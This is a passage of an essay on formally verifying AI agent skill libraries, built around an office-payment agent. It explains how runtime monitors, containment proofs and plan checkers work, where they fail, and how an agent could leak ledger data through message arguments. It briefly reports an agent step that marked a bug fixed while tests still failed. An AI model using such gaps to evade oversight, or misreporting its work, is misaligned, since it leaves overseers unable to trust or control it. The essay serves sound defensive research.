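|---|---|---|
| False precondition | the agent calls `archive` for an invoice it hasn't paid | the current records |
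| Broken rule | the agent copies a page from `read_ledger` into `send_message` | what the agent did earlier and where the text came from |
| Wrong task | the agent pays the invoice the manager wanted to hold | what the manager asked for |

A false precondition is the easiest error to catch, because `archive` can look up the invoice and reject the call. Some rules for the whole agent also hold even with a bad orchestrator. For example, the rule about the balance holds if `pay` rejects any payment that would overdraw the account. The rule about ledger contents isn't protected in this way, because the model writes the messages.

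The company can turn some wrong tasks into false preconditions. It could add a "held" mark to the invoice records and change the contract of `pay` to require that the mark is absent. On Friday `pay` would then refuse, even if the model had forgotten Thursday's conversation. But the manager made the request in a chat message, so the model still has to recognise it as a hold and set the mark, and it can make mistakes when turning a request into a formal condition. The change still helps, because the manager can check the record on Thursday to see whether the agent understood.

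### Choosing from a longer list

To settle an invoice, the orchestrator has to decide which skills to use, how many, and in what order, and each decision depends on the others. An agent that searches its library for the three descriptions closest to "pay the printer" may find `pay` and two other payment skills, but not `approve`, which has to run first. With 100 skills, there are a million possible plans of three calls.

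Duplicate skills make the choice harder. *FAOPs* (Shanghooshabad, 2026) cites a study of 40,285 published skills that found many cases where several skills serve the same purpose. If the office library holds two payment skills and only one checks for the "held" mark, the printer's invoice is safe only if the model picks that one. Both skills could have valid certificates, since their contracts differ.

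The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* found that searching one undivided list of skills often works less well once a library reaches a moderate size. Adding a certified skill to a library can therefore make the orchestrator worse at finding the others, even though their certificates still hold. The size at which this happens will depend on the model and on how similar the skill descriptions are. A library's owner could measure it by collecting past requests with known correct skills, then rerunning them as unrelated skills are added to the list.

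### Limiting what a bad choice can do

One approach is to assume that the orchestrator will sometimes choose badly and to limit the damage. The method Metere proposed in May 2026 for the formal level of skill verification treats the model as an opponent that may request any call at any time. Its one assumption about the surrounding software is that every call passes through the runtime before taking effect.

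The property to prove is *capability containment*, which means that every kind of effect that appears in a session is on the skill's declared list. Three layers support it:

1. **Static analysis of scripts.** A program reads each script without running it and works out every effect the script could have. It replaces exact values with summaries, such as "some file in the cache folder". If a script builds a piece of text and then runs it as code, the analyser can't tell what will happen, so it assumes that any effect is possible and the skill fails.
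2. **Typed tool calls.** One function passes the model's calls to the outside world, and it accepts only calls whose capability is on the list. A type checker confirms this before the system starts, so it doesn't matter what persuaded the model to make a forbidden request.
3. **Bounded model checking.** A program searches all sessions up to a fixed number of calls for one in which something changes in the world without a matching approved entry in the log.

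With ten capabilities, each call has 11 possibilities, counting "something off the list" as one. Eight calls therefore give 11^8 sequences, or about 2.1 × 10^8. A computer that checks a million sequences a second can check them all in less than four minutes, but every extra call multiplies the time by 11.

Metere's worked example is a skill that fetches web pages from one site and summarises them. Its author declared that it could use the network and read files. The static analysis found that the script also wrote to its cache folder, which a reviewer reading the description could easily have missed. The operator, who runs the agent, added this effect to the declared list rather than rewriting the script. The model checker then covered sessions of up to 100 calls. Three capabilities give 4^100 sequences of that length, or about 10^60, which is too many for any program to list. Metere reports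 that Z3, a solver that can reason about many cases at once, ruled out a violation in a few seconds.

The published software doesn't use Z3 by default. Its default model checker goes through the sequences one at a time, and its default static analyser searches the scripts for text patterns, so it could miss an effect that a full analysis would find. Companies can plug in stronger tools, and would need to do so to get the guarantee that the theorems describe.

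The proof also can't establish containment as Metere defines it, because the definition counts every capability the model requests, including requests that the runtime refuses. A model can always ask for something off the list, so no type checker could guarantee containment in that sense. The layers support the weaker and more useful claim that nothing off the list takes effect.

The paper's abstract mentions one remaining weakness, the model's freedom to refuse to act, and the body lists several more. The model can reveal something sensitive in an ordinary message to the user, without using any capability. The world can change after the runtime approves an action but before the action happens. Somebody can pressure or trick a person into approving a call. Metere also assumes that the runtime is correct and leaves the model unverified.

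The agent stays within its permissions in all three of the office faults. An early call to `archive` uses the permission to archive, and the printer's payment uses the permission to pay. Metere counts leaks between skills among the attacks that containment eliminates, because no skill can use another's permissions. But the ledger leak doesn't require that, because the model itself carries the text from one skill to the other.

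Metere also calculates how much an agent can leak with each call. With ten capabilities, the limit is log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. It covers only the choice of capability. The call's arguments can leak more, since the text of a message can hold a page of the accounts.

Containment is still useful for preventing effects that the agent was never meant to have, such as deleting files or contacting an unknown server. To stop the agent from misusing permissions it needs, a system must also check the arguments. The Airlock, for example, requires a proof about the recipient and the amount before it allows a payment.

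### Checking the plan before it runs

A company can instead require a written plan and check it before any skill runs. A gatekeeper in guaranteed safe AI would predict how the plan would affect the world. Three systems from 2026 check only whether the plan is sound in itself.

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) checks workflows that developers have written as graphs. The nodes are steps, such as a model call, a tool call or a person's approval, and the arrows show which step may follow which. In the paper's example, a developer adds a drafting step for ordinary emails and forgets to connect it to the step that sends them. Tests would reveal this only if they included an ordinary email. Agentproof extracts the graph from code written with any of four common agent frameworks, finds the dead end, and prints the path to it.

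The same approach can check that a person approves every payment. The program removes the human steps from the graph and looks for a path from the start to `pay`. If it finds one, some sequence of steps reaches `pay` without an approval. This check is optional, and the default checks only whether the graph has a human step somewhere.

Agentproof turns rules about order into small state machines and runs them alongside the graph. A graph of 12 nodes and a rule with two states give at most 24 combinations, so this check avoids the state explosion that affects systems with many parts running at once. The structural checks take about a tenth of a second on a graph with 5,000 nodes.

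The rules can still be wrong. One of the 15 sample policies is meant to require approval for each software release. As written, it requires an approval step at some point *after* the release, so a workflow that releases the software before anyone approves it passes. If the office wrote its payment rule the same way, the checker would accept a plan that pays the printer before asking the manager for approval.

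Agentproof's results also depend on it reading the graph correctly. In one framework, it identifies human steps by the word "human" in their names, so it would miss an approval step called `manager_review` and wrongly count a step called `humanize_text` that only rewrites a draft. It doesn't check what models write, and if the workflow changes while running, somebody has to check the new version.

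Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 workflows that they had written themselves to include typical defects. Five had structural defects and ten lacked a human step, although some of those ten arguably didn't need one. They say these figures show what the tool can detect, not how common such defects are.

A bigger limit for skill libraries is that the method needs a plan with a fixed shape. The office agent has one model that may call any skill, read the result and call another. Its graph is a single model step with arrows to and from every skill, so the calls can happen in any order. The checker would correctly report that the agent can break almost any rule about order, but that result isn't useful.

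#### Workflows as typed functions

Shanghooshabad, a researcher at JPMorgan Chase, borrows an idea from databases. Database designers put tables into *normal forms*, each of which rules out one kind of inconsistency. FAOPs (functional agent operating procedures) do the same for workflows. Each workflow declares the data fields that it reads and produces, and a compiler checks four forms in turn:

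1. Each step has at most one outside effect, such as one database query or one call to a model.
2. Every field that a step reads already exists, whichever branch the workflow took.
3. Each sequence of steps that several workflows share has one definition, unless somebody has decided to keep separate versions.
4. Each workflow's list of resources matches what its own steps and the workflows it calls actually name.

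For the second form, the compiler goes through the steps in order and keeps a list of the fields available so far. After a branch, it adds only the fields that both arms produce. Suppose one arm calls `approve` and records an approval number, and the other skips approval for small amounts. If `pay` reads the approval number, the compiler rejects the workflow, because on some runs the number won't exist.

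But the compiler checks only that a field exists and has the right type. A field called `status` passes whether its value is "approved" or "rejected". Shanghooshabad plans an extension that would check conditions on the values. For now, FAOPs can catch an unmet precondition only when it shows up as missing data.

The third form would help the orchestrator choose because it merges duplicates, such as the two payment skills. The compiler finds exact copies by comparing steps, and near copies by comparing the meaning of whole definitions. A person or an AI then decides whether the two skills in each pair do the same job.

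The compiler can also identify steps that it may reorder or run at the same time. Two steps are independent if neither changes anything the other reads or changes, and Shanghooshabad proves that swapping such steps leaves the result the same.

All of this depends on accurate declarations. If a label says a step makes one web request, the compiler accepts that without checking whether the code makes five. The fourth form ensures that lists of resources and restrictions are complete, but the program that runs the workflow has to enforce them. Shanghooshabad gives a worked example but no measurements yet, only an informal remark that building a new agent now takes hours instead of weeks.

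FAOPs also sort workflows by how much they leave to a model. At level 0 the workflow uses no model. At level 1 a model may produce values, such as a summary, but doesn't decide which procedures run. At level 2 a model picks and combines registered procedures, and at level 3 it writes new ones, which must pass all four forms before they run. Shanghooshabad expects most workflows in regulated industries to stay at levels 0 and 1.

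The agent that people hope to build from a skill library is at level 2. According to Shanghooshabad, "no unverified logic enters the system" at this level, because every procedure comes from the checked registry. That is true of the procedures but not of their combination. A plan that reads the ledger, has a model write a reply and sends it to a supplier would pass all four forms. Shanghooshabad sets aside the question of how an agent should pick a procedure for a given request.

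#### Proving that each step has what it needs

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the office's chains of contracts. It translates a workflow into Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. Every step gets a precondition and a postcondition, and Lean checks that each precondition follows from what earlier steps establish. This is the argument that `approve`, `pay` and `archive` fit together as a chain.

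The conditions can also describe which information is available to a step. In one workflow for fixing software, the last step had to confirm the fix using evidence gathered in an earlier step. But each step ran without the conversation history, so the last step would not have had that evidence. Lean reported the problem before the workflow ran, and a person reading the instructions could easily have missed it.

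A language model writes the preconditions and postconditions from plain-English instructions, and the proof does not check any condition that the model leaves out. Wang and colleagues also assume that if a step's precondition is true, the model can, but not necessarily will, produce a result that meets its postcondition. The proof therefore shows that the plan could succeed if every step went well, but any step could still fail.

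One test of whether the proofs help in practice used six workflows, three that passed the check and three that failed, picked from 40 written by Claude Opus 4.6. Five models used these workflows on 50 software problems that would usually take an engineer more than an hour. On average, the models solved 58% of the problems with the workflows that passed and 43% with those that failed. On 100 questions about AI research papers, the figures were 37% and 28%.

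This is encouraging, and all five models did better with the workflows that passed. But three workflows of each kind is a small sample, and those that passed also tended to have better retry loops and more precise instructions, so passing the check may partly reflect careful writing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a workflow that fails the check can still produce right answers. Even with a proof, the models failed on about two in five of the software problems.

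After a run, another layer of the system compares what happened with the conditions and finds the step that went wrong. It checks the conditions with Lean where it can, with ordinary code for things like whether a link works, and with another model's judgement for the rest. In one case, it found that a step had marked a bug as fixed while tests were still failing. Revising the workflows using this diagnosis and letting the models try again raised the share of software problems solved by about seven percentage points.

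### Checking each call as it happens

The office agent decides on its next call only after reading the result of the last one, so there may be no complete plan to check. A runtime monitor doesn't need one, because it checks each call when the agent proposes it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce the safety of agents, and judges monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules. It reports that one system, AgentSpec, stopped more than 90% of unsafe actions by code-writing agents and took only milliseconds per rule. Another, ProbGuard, uses records of past runs to estimate the chance that an agent will break a rule. It cut unsafe behaviour by 65% in a test with household agents, and gave warnings up to about 16 seconds ahead in a driving test.

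Most of these guarantees cover one action or a few. That is enough to catch false preconditions, since a monitor can check whether an invoice is paid before it allows `archive`. Rules that depend on history are harder to enforce. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) examined such rules using recorded runs from existing tests of agent security, including 36,700 from one collection and 483 from another. It concluded that the rules work only if the system keeps a reliable record of where each piece of data came from. In the office, a monitor on `send_message` would therefore have to identify which words in a reminder came from the ledger, even after a model has rephrased them.

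#### The verifier tax

Blocking an unsafe action doesn't complete the task. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) measured both safety and task completion on τ-Bench, a test in which agents serve customers by looking up and changing records under a written company policy. The monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents correctly completed fewer than 5% of tasks while following the policy. The checks also made the agents process 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text.

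The two percentages can be so far apart partly because an agent may attempt many unsafe actions in one task. If it attempts ten and the monitor has an independent 94% chance of catching each, the monitor catches all ten only 54% of the time. Even then, an agent that has had ten actions blocked has probably not done what the customer wanted. Agents that would have failed without a monitor also lower the 5% figure, so it doesn't measure harm done by the monitor. It does show that a high rate of blocked actions is weak evidence that the agent did safe and useful work.

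Dantas and colleagues call this the most significant finding on enforcement in their review, but they acknowledge that the evidence is weak. They gave seven of their nine main claims the lowest grade on a standard scale for certainty of evidence, Very Low, which means that further studies would probably produce substantially different figures. The verifier tax rests on one study of one kind of task, and they call for an independent replication. The review may also be incomplete. Three of its authors later screened the results of a repeated search and agreed that 11 missing studies belonged in the review, ten of which had appeared in time to be included.

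Their review also includes a contrary result from Agent-C, which checks a call while the model is still writing it and steers the model towards one that obeys the rules. With GPT-5, the share of runs that followed the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and the share of tasks completed rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. Dantas and colleagues attribute this to Agent-C offering a permitted alternative where other monitors only refuse. That explanation is plausible, but the two studies used different tests and rules, so comparing them can't show how much of the gap it explains.

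Offering an alternative also has a risk that a refusal doesn't, because the alternative may be permitted but unwanted. Suppose the office agent tries to pay a €600 invoice from an account that holds €500. A system that must produce some permitted payment could pay €500 towards the bill or pay a different supplier. Either payment would keep the balance at or above zero, so checking the rules would reveal no error, even though the manager may have wanted neither.

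Monitors need formal rules, which somebody has to write. *Soteria* (2026), a system that combines verified planning with checks at run time, needed a few hours of work for each of three tests, two of them later versions of the airline and retail tasks in τ-Bench. Most of that time was spent reading the policy documents and checking the rules that the software had generated from them. A few hours is little work for a policy that covers thousands of customers, but a lot for a single request, such as the manager's message about the printer.

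### Can a rulebook clear every safe program?

Orchestrators increasingly write new code as well as call skills, so a company might want a fixed set of rules to tell safe programs from unsafe ones. In November 2026, Pérez-Acle proved in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that any such rules must either accept at least one unsafe program or reject at least one safe one.

In the theorem's setting, an assistant writes a program and a gatekeeper decides from the code alone whether it may run. The norm is fixed, for example that a program must never empty the company's account. The gatekeeper has a finite rulebook, and every program the rulebook permits must have evidence that a machine can check in finite time. There is no limit on the length of the evidence or on how long the gatekeeper may search for it.

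The proof uses programs that each search for a solution to some puzzle and empty the account if they find one. If the puzzle has no solution, the search never ends and the program is safe. Evidence that the program is safe is therefore evidence that the search never ends. A rulebook with evidence for every safe program would let us confirm, for every computation that runs forever, that it does so. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem shows that this is impossible.

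One such program looks for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, and Pérez-Acle describes it as still open. Running the program for a million steps reveals no problem, but certifying it as safe would require proving the conjecture.

Unsafe programs, by contrast, can be detected by running them. If a program empties the account, a long enough simulation will show it, so a rulebook can in principle list every violation. For two other norms, no complete rulebook exists for either the programs that comply or the programs that don't. One norm requires a program's published output to be the same whatever a secret value is. Two outputs that agree so far may differ later, and when one output stops early, nobody can be sure that the program isn't just slow. The other norm requires a program to answer every request eventually,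 and a finite record can't show whether it will answer requests that haven't arrived.

The theorem excludes one specific combination. No rulebook can admit every safe program, admit no unsafe ones, and back each permission with evidence that a machine can check, when the programs may do any computation and run for any length of time. Each condition matters:

- A gatekeeper that may refuse some safe programs escapes the theorem. Metere's static analysis does this when it rejects every script that builds and runs its own code. A longer rulebook admits more programs but never all of them, because any sound rulebook of *n* bits leaves out some safe program of about *n* bits.
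- A time limit also changes the answer. If only the first million steps matter, the gatekeeper can simulate them and see. But a gatekeeper that is always right must then spend nearly the whole limit on some programs, so the check can cost as much as the run.

In Pérez-Acle's simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the problems came from programs built to cause them, not from typical ones. The paper doesn't claim that deployed agents fail, or say how often they might. It also proposes a more realistic job for the gatekeeper, which is to find a checkable list that contains every program it must admit and none it must refuse. The gatekeeper can then admit or refuse the remaining programs, whichever is convenient. For example, the company could require the list to include its ordinary procedures for settling and archiving invoices, and it wouldn't matter if the gatekeeper also refused a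 program that tests Goldbach's conjecture.

For an agent that acts only through certified skills, the theorem matters much less, because the company doesn't have to predict what the program will do. The company could even run the program with the puzzle. If that program found a solution and tried to empty the account, it would have to call `pay`, which rejects any payment without an approved invoice. The theorem applies in full when the orchestrator writes code that can reach the account without going through `pay`.

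## What must be verified again when the library changes

`pay` protects the company only while its proof matches the code in use and how the bank actually works. Engineers fix bugs, managers ask for new skills and banks change their terms, so a verified library may need new proofs within a few months. The amount of work depends on what has changed.

### Four kinds of change

Suppose an engineer rewrites `archive` to run faster without changing its contract. The engineer only needs to prove that the new code meets the contract. The other proofs used only the contract, so they remain valid. This works only if the contract covers everything that other skills rely on. If the new `archive` locks records in a different order, it may deadlock with `pay` even though its precondition and postcondition are unchanged.

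Changing a contract takes more work. If the company adds the "held" mark to the contract of `pay`, every procedure that calls `pay` must now establish that the invoice isn't on hold. The office has one such procedure, the chain that settles an invoice, but if a larger library had thirty, the engineer would have to reopen all thirty proofs. The old proofs still work, however, if the new contract assumes no more than the old one and guarantees no less.

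A new skill needs its own proof, including a proof that it keeps the rules for the whole agent. If skills run one at a time, the existing proofs stand. If they overlap, the owner must also check the newcomer against every skill that shares state with it. Take the earlier library of 100 skills, each with ten statements in its proof and five steps that change something, which needed 500,000 checks for interference. Adding one skill needs 10,050 more:

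- 5,000 for its five steps against the other skills' 1,000 statements
- 5,000 for the other skills' 500 steps against its ten statements
- 50 for two copies of the new skill running together

A new skill adds its capabilities to the library's pool, so the owner has to repeat Spera's check on the whole set, which takes a fraction of a second. If the check fails, the owner may have to change old skills as well as the new one.

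The surroundings can also change, and then proofs can stop applying although nobody has touched the library.

### A bank fee of one euro

Suppose the bank starts charging €1 for each payment. If the balance is €60 and the agent pays an approved €60 invoice, the balance ends at −€1, which breaks the company's first rule.

The proof about `pay` assumed that a payment of *a* lowers the balance by exactly *a*. The balance now falls by *a* + 1, so the postcondition of `pay` is false after every payment. A payment breaks the rule only when the balance is at least *a* but less than *a* + 1. To repair the skill, the engineer makes `pay` check for a balance of at least *a* + 1 and adds the fee to its precondition and postcondition.

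| Proof | After the fee | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `pay` meets its contract | redo | the code and both halves of the contract change |
| `pay` keeps the balance at or above zero | redo | the proof must now subtract *a* + 1 |
| the other four skills meet their contracts and keep the balance at or above zero | stands | none of them moves money |
| the agent never pays an invoice twice | rerun | the argument is the same, but it must cover the new code of `pay` |
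| `approve`, `pay` and `archive` together settle an invoice | redo | the chain must start with a balance of at least *a* + 1 |
| the agent can settle two €600 invoices | redo | the job needs €1,202 instead of €1,200 |

The repair is easy once somebody knows about the fee. But a program that rechecked every proof in the library on the day the fee began would find no errors. The proof shows that *if* a payment lowers the balance by exactly *a*, the rule holds, and that conditional statement is still true. The signatures on the files would also still match.

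Therefore, either somebody has to read the bank's letter and remember which skills assume that payments are free, or the system has to compare the balance after each payment with the balance it predicted. The comparison would reveal the fee at the first payment, which is soon enough if the account holds plenty of money but too late if it holds exactly €60.

A more general assumption would have lasted longer, but somebody would have had to think of fees in advance. If `pay` had always looked up the bank's fee, and the proof had assumed only that the bank takes no more than the amount plus the quoted fee, a fee rise from €0 to €1 would have needed no new proof.

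The behavior of a skill written in prose depends partly on the model that reads it, so a new model can change what the skill does even if its text stays the same. In trials by Xie and colleagues, GPT-5.5 caused harm far more often than GPT-5.4 with the same skills.

### What changes cost the seL4 team

A detailed record of this effort comes from seL4, a small operating-system kernel that the Trustworthy Systems group in Sydney finished proving correct in 2009. A kernel controls access to the computer's hardware and keeps other programs apart. The group reports that the proof covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C and ran to 200,000 lines, or about 27 for each line of code. The project took about 25 person-years, of which about two went into writing the kernel and 20 into the proof. Nine of those 20 went into tools and libraries, and the group estimated that proving a second kernel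 of this kind would take six person-years.

The developers couldn't give a general price for later changes, but they recorded some examples.

| Change | Work on the kernel | Work on the proof |
|---|---|---|
| a small local optimisation | about a day | two or three days |
| a new call that bundles several existing calls | a day | less than a week |
| interrupts, page tables and address spaces | several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
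| single-use permissions for replying to a message | less than 5% of the code | about a person-year |

The optimisation resembles the faster `archive` because it did not change the behaviour that other proofs relied on. Interrupts and page tables added many new invariants that every kernel operation had to preserve. The reply permissions needed little code, but they made the kernel create and delete permissions in places the old proof had not allowed for. Some of the conditions needed to do this safely did not hold there, so the team had to change invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel. The amount of proof work therefore depended much more on how many shared invariants a change affected than on how much code it involved.

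The team also saved some work, because it no longer had implementation bugs to fix in the verified code.

A developer of seL4 wrote on the project's mailing list that updating the proof is "significant work" but manageable, partly because the team picks changes that suit the existing design. The team also tries out features without verifying them, and some of these have stayed on an experimental branch because they need more work first. Verifying again therefore also delays improvements for users of the verified version.

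Moving to a new processor changes the software's surroundings. The seL4 project has completed its security proofs for 64-bit Arm chips, including the proof that one program can't learn another's data without permission. According to a talk at the 2026 seL4 Summit, these chips introduced registers that can keep their contents when the kernel switches between programs, and the team needed new proof techniques to handle them.

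### One specialist, five agents and five weeks

AI has since made proofs much easier to write. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes how one person directed five long-running AI agents to build a small computer system and verify much of it in five weeks. The agents were Claude models on consumer subscriptions. The system includes an application, a compiler, a program that shares the processor among tasks, and the design of the processor itself. Hickey read none of the proofs and wrote none of the hardware code.

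For each request, the agents return an implementation, a formal specification, a proof that the implementation meets it, tests, and a simpler restatement of the specification. They also prove that the specification implies the restatement, so Hickey can read the restatement knowing the agents proved that the implementation meets at least that. Lean checks each proof, so Hickey doesn't have to trust the agents that wrote it.

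Between July 7 and July 20, the project logged 255 errors, including claims that went further than the measurements behind them, outdated citations and faulty formal statements. No incorrect proof entered the record, as expected, because the checker rejects incorrect proofs. The other errors are more informative because a proof checker can't catch some of them, such as outdated citations. Only the first 78 errors were broken down by type, so the log doesn't show which kinds were most common. Hickey nevertheless argues that mistakes now occur in the statements and designs, which is where people still have to look.

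The verification also covers less than "from application to silicon" might suggest. The design that Hickey submitted for manufacture on August 10 had 902 flip-flops, circuit elements that each store one bit. Of these, 288 came from designs that Lean had checked, while agents wrote the hardware code for the other 614 directly. Other automatic tools compared the hardware code with the final circuit. Hickey then revised the design and had not yet repeated the count, so the paper gives no figure for the version that went to manufacture. No physical chip exists yet, and delivery is estimated for May 2027.

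Hickey, a specialist who had spent years building proof systems, doesn't claim that other people could do the same. The paper also can't show what verification costs. Hickey calculated a cost ratio but withdrew it the same day, when a second run changed it by a factor of 52. The project started from an empty repository, so it is better evidence about building a verified system than about maintaining one for years.

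Other work from 2026 also suggests that proofs are getting easier to produce. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* combined a language model with conventional proof tools and proved up to 77.6% of a set of theorems from seL4. However, the seL4 team had already worked out what those theorems should state. In the first stage of the original proof, about 80% of the effort went into establishing invariants, and someone had to think of each one before it could be proved.

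In *Full-stack verification is the new trend* (November 2026), the programming-languages researcher Alcides Fonseca collects several company announcements. Harmonic's agent fixed bugs in a C library for arithmetic on very large numbers and proved that a faster version was equivalent to the original. Anthropic and the startup Theorem verified open-source software running on a RISC-V processor, and proved isolation properties of a sandbox built on a teaching operating system. Fonseca thinks that AI has lowered the barrier that limited full verification to a few experts, but warns that companies currently subsidise the price of running these models. The announcements show that such proofs are possible, but not how many attempts fail.

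In *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), the research organisation RAND examines whether formal methods could secure the infrastructure that AI runs on. In *High Voltage*, the software company Galois, working with RAND, plans to have an AI-assisted team try to verify about 1,200 lines of existing Linux kernel code that set up encrypted WireGuard connections. If the attempt fails, Galois promises to document where the tools fell short, which would help fill the gap left by the announcements.

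These cases mostly concern first proofs. *Agent-Based Automated Proof Engineering in Real Formal Libraries* (Li, 2025) points out that maintaining a large library takes different work, such as adapting proofs when their dependencies change, and that existing tests of AI provers largely ignore it. Li's team built a test from real changes to a library. AI has probably reduced the effort of maintenance as well, since reopening thirty proofs is a much smaller problem if an agent can do each one in an hour. But nobody has yet measured this reduction as carefully as the seL4 team recorded its own effort.

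### Why retraining voids a certificate

A certificate for a learned skill covers one specific neural network. Engineers can't treat retraining as a local edit, because it changes the network's weights, which can change what the skill does in any state, including states the new training data didn't cover.

Suppose a cart has to reach a mark on the floor, and *x* is its position relative to the mark. The certified controller moves the cart from *x* to 0.8*x* at each step. Its certificate shows that the distance |*x*| always falls, because 0.8|*x*| is less than |*x*| unless the cart is already at the mark. Engineers then retrain the controller to move the cart faster.

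- If the new controller overshoots a little and moves the cart to −0.5*x*, the distance still halves at each step, so the old score still works.
- If it moves the cart to −1.1*x*, a distance of 1 metre grows to 1.1 metres and then 1.21, so the cart swings further and further from the mark.

The old certificate applies to neither controller until somebody repeats the check. Repeating the check is easier than finding a suitable score, which can be hard for a robot with many joints, so engineers can try the old score first and search for a new one only if it fails. The new controller may be fine even if the old score fails, because a different score might work.

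Checking can take a lot of computation. One way to check a neural controller is to divide the possible states into small regions and test each. With 100 intervals for each measurement, two measurements give 10,000 regions and six give a trillion. Proofs about ordinary code are usually much easier to recheck. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, but a computer reruns it after each change and shows which parts fail.

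Certificates based on testing have no such shortcut. An engineer who needed 30,000 runs without a failure to show that a skill was 99.99% reliable would need another 30,000 after retraining it.

### Defects that build up in a library

Many small changes can also make a library worse, even if each skill still works alone. *SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) calls the accumulated defects *skill technical debt*. These defects include duplicates, outdated copies, skills whose output nobody checks, and skills whose output no longer fits the next skill's input.

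SkillOps gives each skill a contract that lists its preconditions, operation, output, output checks and known ways of failing. It also records which skills depend on, are compatible with or duplicate one another. Fixed rules then merge duplicates, repair or retire failing skills, add missing checks, and insert converters between skills whose formats don't match. A pass over 2,000 skills takes less than a second and makes almost no calls to a language model.

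Song and colleagues tested SkillOps with GPT-4o-mini on ALFWorld, a set of household chores in text form. With a library of 200 skills, the full system, which maintains the library and plans tasks, succeeded on 79.5% of the chores, compared with 70.6% for the best alternative. The planner contributed more than library maintenance did, since success fell to 15.7% without the planner and to 71.9% without maintenance.

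The researchers also cleaned the library and gave it to seven other agents, whose success rates rose by 0 to 2.9 percentage points. The largest gain, from 38.2% to 41.1%, was for an agent that picks skills by keyword and meaning. In the main comparison, the 95% intervals for similar agents spanned about eight points, so the smaller gains could easily be due to chance.

When the researchers expanded the library from 200 to 2,000 skills and raised the share of defective ones from 15% to 90%, SkillOps stayed at about 80% and finished 31 points ahead of the next-best agent. But the other agents didn't receive the correct arguments for each skill, as they had in the main comparison. That change alone had cut the best alternative from 70.6% to 51.0% at 200 skills. Most of the added skills were also copies that the researchers had damaged in ways the rules were designed to find. The experiment therefore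 shows that the rules can find such defects, but not how often they occur in real libraries.

Automatic maintenance of a certified library creates more proof work. Merging two identical copies needs no new proof, because the same proof covers both. But repairing a skill produces a new implementation to verify, retiring one means re-verifying every procedure that calls it, and adding a converter creates a new skill with its own contract to prove. SkillOps checks outputs as the skills run but doesn't prove anything about the repaired code, so a library's owner would have to add that step.

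### The work that remains

Finding proofs has become much easier, but people still have to decide what to prove. A log covering 4.86 days near the end of Hickey's project showed at least 37 hours of human involvement, although this counted pauses of up to 20 minutes. Hickey became more involved over the five weeks, and the work shifted from operating the tools to deciding on statements and designs. People have to make such decisions again whenever a contract changes. In the bank fee example, an agent could quickly redo the proofs for `pay`, but the company would still have to decide whether to hold a €60 invoice when the account contains exactly €60, or pay it and let the fee overdraw the account.

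Good design can limit how much people have to review after a change. At the seL4 Summit, ABB, which makes control systems for power and transport, described a platform it has been evaluating because new EU rules require software updates throughout a product's life. The platform uses seL4 to keep certified safety functions apart from other software on the same machine, so engineers could update the other software without breaking the assumptions behind the certificates.

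Such separation can't keep the bank from changing its fees. ARIA hopes AI will speed up mathematical modelling as well as proof, which could make it quicker to correct a model once somebody knows it is wrong. To find out sooner, the company could keep a single list of its assumptions about the bank, test them regularly, and note which skills rely on each. A nightly payment of one cent between two of its own accounts would have revealed the new fee at a cost of €1, but only if somebody had put "payments are free" on the list.

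## Whether a certified library can cover open-ended tasks

The office agent's five skills could handle every request so far. If the manager now asks it to "negotiate better terms with this supplier", the agent can send the supplier a message, but no combination of its skills will read the reply or record new terms. Some requests will fall outside every combination a fixed library allows, however many there are.

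A language model could write the missing skills in minutes, but they would not be certified. The company could refuse the request, run the new skills uncertified, or certify them while the supplier waits. AI agents now write proofs quickly, so certifying on demand is realistic for a skill such as `read_replies`, which fetches the supplier's messages and changes nothing.

Nobody has specified what a proof about `negotiate` should establish. A "better" deal could mean a lower price, more time to pay or faster delivery. If the specification requires a price per box at least 5% lower, the skill can meet it by promising to buy three times as many boxes. If the company adds that the quantity must stay the same, the skill can accept a ten-year contract. The manager would recognise each of these as a bad deal, but couldn't list every bad deal in advance.

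### What a partial specification is worth

Some tasks, such as moving a paid invoice to the archive, have a complete specification. Others have results that are easy to check, although success isn't guaranteed. For example, a program can confirm that a proof is correct, but no skill finds a proof every time. An agent can attempt such a task with uncertified methods and keep only the results that pass the check.

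Negotiation fits neither description, but it has a *partial specification*, which states some of what the company wants. Suppose a box order is worth €6,000 to the company, and an engineer proves that `negotiate` never commits the company to more than €10,000. The proof holds for every supplier, including one who writes persuasive messages. But a skill that rejects every offer would also stay within this limit, as would one that accepts a supplier's first offer of €9,999.

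The proof therefore limits the loss on this order to €4,000. If the agent places similar orders with 20 suppliers, it could lose €80,000, unless a second limit covers all the orders together.

The limit also has to apply to the total cost. If the skill compares only the monthly payment with €10,000, it will accept €400 a month for three years, which comes to €14,400. Free text causes a harder problem, because a supplier may read "we expect to double our order next year" as a promise. To make the proof cover what the company agrees to, the engineer could have the model fill in a price, a quantity and a duration, and let fixed code write the message. That skill is much easier to certify, but it probably negotiates less well, since it can't explain, persuade or suggest an unusual arrangement.

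### Translating a request into a formal goal

Even when a formal goal exists, someone has to translate the manager's words into it. Researchers often test this translation with PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. One PDDL file, the domain, describes the possible actions with their preconditions and effects. A second file, the problem, lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. A planner then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

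Dantas and colleagues report results from Planetarium, a benchmark that checks whether a generated problem file means the same as a reference file. GPT-4o, now an old model, wrote files with valid syntax 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best model with extra training for the task reached 34.2%. A planner can produce a provably correct plan from a valid file with the wrong meaning, but the plan will solve the wrong problem.

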